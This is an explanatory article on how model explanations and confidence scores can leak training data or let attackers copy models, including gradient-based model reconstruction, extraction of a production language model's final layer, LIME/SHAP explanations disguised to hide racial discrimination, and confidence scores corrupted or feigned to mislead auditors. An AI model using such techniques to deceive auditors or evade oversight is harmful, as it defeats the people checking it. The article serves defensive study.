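In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. This can do harm even if the attacker already has the record. If a clinic trained a model only on its HIV patients, for example, learning that a person's record was in the training data reveals that person's diagnosis.

In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) tested whether explanations let an attacker tell if a record was in a model's training data. They mainly studied gradients, which measure how strongly the model's output responds to a small change in each feature. Training tends to move a model's decision boundary away from the training examples, so small changes to those examples barely affect the output. A large gradient therefore suggests that a record was not in the training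 data. Half of the records in the test came from the training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Data | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on new data | Did gradients reveal membership? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping histories | 100% | 75% | Yes |
| Hospital stays in Texas | 98% | 52% | Yes |
| Photographs, 10 classes | 93% | 53% | No |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 97% | 29% | No |
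| Diabetic patients | 64% | 61% | No |
| Census records | 85% | 85% | No |

The attack worked only on models that did much better on their training data than on new data. Even a large gap was not enough with photographs, because gradients varied too much from one photograph to another. Attacks on LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered inputs, did no better than guessing.

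Explanations by example leaked far more. Shokri and colleagues tested a method that shows the training records with the most influence on a prediction. A training record often has a large influence on its own prediction, so an attacker who submits one may see it in the explanation. With five examples shown, this happened for 21% of census records, 24% of animal photographs and 63% of diabetic patients' records. Unusual records were often at greater risk. In a set of mostly dog and fish photographs, 0.6% showed birds, and the method revealed 84% of those. However, the records of Black people in the census data were less likely than average to be revealed.

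Past cases can help users check an answer, but showing real ones can expose the people they describe.

Later attacks have been more successful. Oksuz and colleagues describe one by Liu and colleagues that used seven explanation methods, including LIME and SmoothGrad. Given one photograph from the training data and one from outside it, the attack ranked the training photograph higher about 92% to 93% of the time. A version without explanations also did much better than older attacks, so explanations account for only part of the improvement.

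Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (*DeepLeak*, 2026) tested 15 explanation methods on image classifiers and reported up to 74.9% more leakage than earlier work. This figure is a worst case because the researchers gave the attacker part of the real training data and kept the best of 20 attempts. They also trained the attack on outside images from a different source, so it may have learned partly to tell the sources apart.

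An explanation can also reveal information about the person whose case it explains, even if that person was never in the training data. Suppose a simple credit model adds 0.4 percentage points to an applicant's score for every €1,000 of income, and the average income is €40,000. If the features are unrelated, a SHAP value of 8 points for income means the applicant earns €20,000 more than average, or €60,000. Someone who knows the model can work this out from the SHAP chart alone. Oksuz and colleagues cite a proof by Toma and Kikuchi that exact SHAP values allow perfect reconstruction of the inputs to linear models. For more complex models, attackers can only estimate the inputs.

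### Copying a model

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) showed in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* that explaining a model's outputs with gradients makes the model much easier to copy. If a model's score is 3 × income − 2 × debts, the gradient is 3 for income and −2 for debts for every applicant, so one explanation reveals the entire model.

Neural networks take more queries to copy. In an experiment with handwritten digits, a copy of a small network reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries that returned gradients, compared with 1,000 queries without gradients. For two larger networks that classified photographs, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold.

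SmoothGrad explanations were about as useful as raw gradients for copying a model, although they had not revealed whose data was used for training in the tests by Shokri and colleagues. An explanation that protects the people in the training data may therefore do nothing to prevent the model from being copied.

Other kinds of explanation also help attackers copy a model. A counterfactual explanation shows a point on the other side of the decision boundary, which helps an attacker locate the boundary. Oksuz and colleagues report that one such attack produced a copy that agreed with the original on about 93% of cases after 1,000 queries. They also describe a study that changed little except whether the attacker received explanations. The explanations raised the copy's accuracy by 1.25 to 9.25 percentage points, depending on the images.

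### Confidence scores leak too

Attackers can use confidence scores for the same purposes. Each exact score from a logistic regression gives an attacker one equation about the model's weights, so an attacker can work out a model with *n* features from *n* + 1 well-chosen inputs. Scores can also reveal whether a record was in the training data, because models are often more confident about records they were trained on. In tests by Shokri and colleagues, wherever attacks that used both confidence and the correct answer worked, attacks that used only confidence were nearly as accurate.

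A designer who already shows confidence scores needs to know how much more an explanation would reveal. Oksuz and colleagues define this as

Δ = *M*(with explanation) − *M*(without explanation)

where *M* is the attack's success and everything else stays the same. The size of Δ varies. Shokri and colleagues found that combining explanations with confidence scores worked no better than using whichever was more revealing alone. But Oksuz and colleagues cite a 2025 preprint on brain recordings in which counterfactual explanations raised the accuracy of a membership attack from 58% to 77%, so Δ was 19 points.

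Protecting only confidence scores or only explanations may not help much. The MemGuard defense adds noise to confidence scores but leaves explanations unchanged. Attacks that used explanations still ranked training records above non-training records 87% to 89% of the time against it.

### Explanations that hide what a model uses

The people who run a system can also deliberately make its signals misleading. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models that discriminated by race or gender but whose explanations looked harmless. LIME and SHAP explain a model by testing it on altered cases. These often look unlike real ones, so a dishonest developer can build a model that discriminates against real people but behaves fairly on the altered cases.

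One of these models predicted whether defendants would reoffend using only their race. After the researchers disguised it, LIME ranked an irrelevant feature first for every defendant in the test data, and the predictions did not change. The disguise worked less well against SHAP. It moved race out of first place for 84% of defendants and changed 9% of the predictions.

In this attack, the developer deliberately shows the user an unfaithful explanation. Comparing the explanation with expert knowledge doesn't expose the deception, because the developer can choose reasons that an expert would accept. A regulator who relied on LIME would approve the model. *SHLIME* (2025) explores ways to make LIME and SHAP more resistant to this attack.

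### Confidence that points the wrong way

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, showed that an outsider can corrupt a network's confidence scores without changing its answers. Tiny changes to images lowered the network's confidence in its correct answers and raised its confidence in its wrong ones. The researchers measured the average error rate among the answers a user would keep at different confidence thresholds. The strongest attack, which did not require access to a network's internals, made this rate 3.5 to 6.5 times as high for five networks that classified photographs.

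An attacker with full access could do more. After such an attack, one network was still right on 77.7% of images, but almost all of the answers in its most confident fifth were wrong.

In the earlier example with 100 questions, a user who follows the AI on its 60 confident answers and answers the other 40 alone gets 82 right. Suppose an attacker changes the scores so that the 60 confident answers include all 22 of the AI's errors. The same user now gets 38 of the 60 right, plus 28 of the other 40, or 66 in total. Someone who ignored the scores and always followed the AI would still get 78. The attack therefore does the most harm to people who have learned to use confidence scores, and monitoring the AI's accuracy would not reveal it.

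Abstention is vulnerable for the same reason. Galil and El-Yaniv attacked a network designed to reject images it was likely to get wrong, and the error rate among the images it accepted rose from 0.7% to 8.3%.

The attacker needs the correct answers, or another model that usually predicts them. Combining several networks made the attack less effective but did not stop it. With five networks combined, the average error rate still rose about 4.6-fold when the attacker planned the attack using networks of a different kind, and 6-fold using networks of the same kind.

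### Uncertainty as an excuse

*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes how an organization could use false uncertainty to discriminate. A lender that openly rejects a group of applicants may attract the attention of regulators. It could instead train its model to report low confidence in its predictions for that group, then use this "uncertainty" to justify a slow, demanding review that many applicants would abandon. The model can still predict correctly whether they would repay, so a check of its accuracy would find nothing wrong.

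Low confidence here, unlike in legitimate abstention, means only that the lender does not want the customer. A loan officer who trusts the confidence score will doubt predictions that are usually right.

Rabanser and colleagues propose checking whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose the model is correct for 95% of the targeted applicants but reports only 60% confidence. An auditor who looks at that group will see a 35-percentage-point gap. But if the group makes up 2% of all applicants, it adds at most 0.7 points to the overall calibration error, which an auditor could easily miss. The auditor therefore needs test cases from the people who might be targeted.

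The lender could also show the auditor an honest model and use a different one for customers, or make up the scores. The proposed audit uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets the lender prove the scores came from the model in use without revealing the model. The audit can show that confidence is too low, but not whether the lender intended this.

### What language-model providers withhold

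Providers of language models have faced a similar choice about how much reasoning to show. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users a summary instead of the full reasoning. Its announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning for signs of misbehavior. OpenAI wanted to leave the reasoning unaltered for monitoring, so it might contain material unsuitable for users.

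Anthropic showed the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. With the Claude 4 models three months later, it began using a smaller model to summarize long reasoning. The company lists preventing misuse as a reason in its developer documentation. By contrast, the Chinese company DeepSeek published both its R1 model and the model's reasoning in January 2025, and allowed others to train models on R1's output.

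Providers also limit access to the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues used these probabilities to recover the final layer of two small, older OpenAI models for less than $20. OpenAI and Google changed their services in response. OpenAI has limited developers to the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each position, and its early reasoning models returned none.

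These limits also affect honest users. A summary may leave out a contradiction that would have warned a reader. Without token probabilities, a developer who wants a confidence score has to ask the model to state one or pay for several answers and compare them. As Oksuz and colleagues note, researchers have done little work on attacks that use explanations from language models, so it is hard to say how much these limits improve security.

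### Defenses and what they cost users

Rounding is the easiest defense. A person gains nothing from seeing 91.37% instead of 91%, but an attacker who is solving equations loses precision and needs more queries. Rounding does little to hide whether a record was in the training data if the model is 99% confident about its training records and 75% confident about others. Very coarse rounding also harms users. In the example with 100 questions, if a system described both 90% and 60% as "probably right", users couldn't tell those answers apart. Their best option would be to follow every answer, which would get them 78 right instead of 82.

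Altering explanations can make them less useful to attackers, but the effect depends on the attack. Ben Hmida and colleagues reduced membership leakage by 46.5% to 95% by adding noise to explanations, removing their small values, capping their large ones or adjusting the explanation method's settings. In another study reviewed by Oksuz and colleagues, altering explanations changed the accuracy of a copied model by at most 0.65 percentage points. An attacker may also be able to average out the noise by repeating the same query.

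Ben Hmida and colleagues report that their defenses reduced the usefulness of explanations by no more than 3.3% on average. But they measured usefulness by how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. An explanation identical for every case would get a perfect score, even though users could learn nothing from it. In the vehicle example, where the turret contributed 20 points and the camouflage 15, noise of a few points could reverse their order and lead the analyst to check the wrong feature.

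Differential privacy adds noise during training to formally guarantee a limit on how much any one record can affect the model. This guarantee also covers explanations calculated only from that model, but Liu and colleagues found that practical versions of differential privacy could substantially reduce both accuracy and the quality of explanations. The guarantee doesn't cover the person whose case is being explained, and it doesn't prevent copying.

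Organizations can also limit access by role. A hospital might show detailed explanations to doctors, give patients a short summary and limit the number of queries from each account. It would have to protect stored explanations as carefully as medical records. These restrictions leave people outside the organization with less information for challenging a decision. An attacker can still spread queries over many accounts, or build explanations from the model's predictions alone.

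Audits let an outsider check a system without publishing its details, but they take time and need suitable test data, and an auditor who relies on LIME or SHAP can be fooled. Keeping records of who asked for which explanations can help detect attacks, but the records contain sensitive information. Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no single defense covers every way of obtaining an explanation, so designers have to decide what they most need to protect.

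### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent and secure. Under Article 13, they must be transparent enough for the organizations that use them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and override its output. Article 15 requires appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, protection against attacks on confidentiality.

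These duties do not yet apply. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for systems used in areas such as credit and employment, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, so the vehicle classifier would be exempt.

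The Act does not require a confidence score for every output or a particular kind of explanation. Article 13 covers information for organizations that use a system, so a developer can give them details it does not publish. But Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the AI's role and the main reasons for the decision. A lender would therefore have to give applicants a useful explanation without revealing too much about its model or other customers.

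Article 13 also requires developers to state how accurate their system is. That figure would not reveal corrupted confidence scores or feigned uncertainty, since both can leave accuracy unchanged. To detect them, a developer or regulator would have to test whether the scores still separate right answers from wrong ones, including for small groups and under attack.
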